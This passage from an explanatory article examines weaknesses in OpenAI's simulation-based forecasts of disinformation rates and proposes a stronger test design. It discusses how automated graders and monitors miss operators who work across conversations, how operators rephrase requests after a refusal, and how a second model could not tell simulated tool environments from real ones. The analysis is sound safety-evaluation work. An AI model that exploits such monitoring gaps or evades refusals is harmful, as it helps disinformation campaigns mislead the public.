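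Operators may be too rare to measure even in traffic that the study covers. In the invented month described earlier, operators obtained 120 pieces of disinformation in 1,000,000 requests, so a random sample of 200,000 answers would contain about 24 of them. If operators were a hundred times rarer, about four in five such samples would contain none of their disinformation. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it describes the method as a complement to red-teaming.

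A forecast and the outcome can also match closely when both are wrong, because the same automatic grader produced both. Suppose a grader catches 80% of disinformation and wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 harmless answers. If the true rate falls from 20 to 10 per 100,000, the flagged rate falls from 26 to 18. A perfect simulation would forecast exactly 18, and the developer would report an improvement of 31% when the true improvement was 50%.

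OpenAI has found at least one problem of this kind in its own tests. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it traced a low score on hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Disinformation operators also commonly translate text, and a grader that sees only one conversation would usually miss the campaign behind it.

The simulation also regenerates only one answer per conversation. If the new model refuses where the old one complied, an operator would probably rephrase the request, but the simulation ends at the refusal. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments used ordinary traffic, in which few people try to get around a refusal.

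Finally, OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders, held the data and assessed its own models. Registering the forecasts made them harder to adjust afterwards, and the researchers disclosed two corrections that weakened their results. One fixed a transcription error that had made the forecast for the last model look worse than it was. But outsiders can't recalculate the real rates, because the conversations are private.

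### What a comparable test would need

A provider that wanted to test disinformation forecasts would first have to find enough disinformation. Random sampling is inefficient for this, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the more suspicious conversations at a higher rate and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose that account-level signals mark 0.5% of requests as suspicious and the filter fails on 2% of those. The suspicious requests then contribute 10 failures per 100,000 requests overall. Experts could estimate that contribution with a standard error of 1.6 per 100,000 by labelling the answers to 2,000 suspicious requests, while a uniform sample of all traffic would need about 400,000 labels for the same precision.

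This works only for operators whose accounts look suspicious. If experts label another 2,000 answers from the remaining traffic and find no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 150 failures per 100,000 answers. Lowering it to 1 per 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers with no failures, so the provider would need a cheap automated judge and would have to check its false alarms carefully. The published results should therefore report separate rates for suspected operators and for everyone else.

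The sample should include API traffic and, where operators use agents, the tools those agents call. OpenAI has shown that such tools can be imitated for coding. It had a second model imitate them, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Imitating a social network on which an operator posts comments and reads the replies may be harder.

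A grader's error rates can change with the model, so experts would have to label random samples of flagged and unflagged answers before and after release. Ideally, they would not know which answers came from the simulation.

Before anyone looks at the results, the provider should register several forecasts of the same rate, such as the raw crowd result, the reweighted crowd and expert estimate, the deployment simulation and the last model's rate. If the reweighted estimate isn't more accurate than the last model's rate over several releases, the red-team data add little to the forecast, though they may still be useful for finding new kinds of failure. Each release adds only one point per category, so a fit would need many releases or a model that shares information between categories, like the partial pooling described earlier.

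The provider would also have to keep the old measurement pipeline running long enough to check each forecast, which OpenAI failed to do for GPT-5.5. An outside body could hold the registered forecasts, draw the samples and supervise the labelling without publishing any conversations. To test whether the forecasts work for new operators, it could use requests from accounts the provider bans after release, although this would leave out accounts the provider did not catch.
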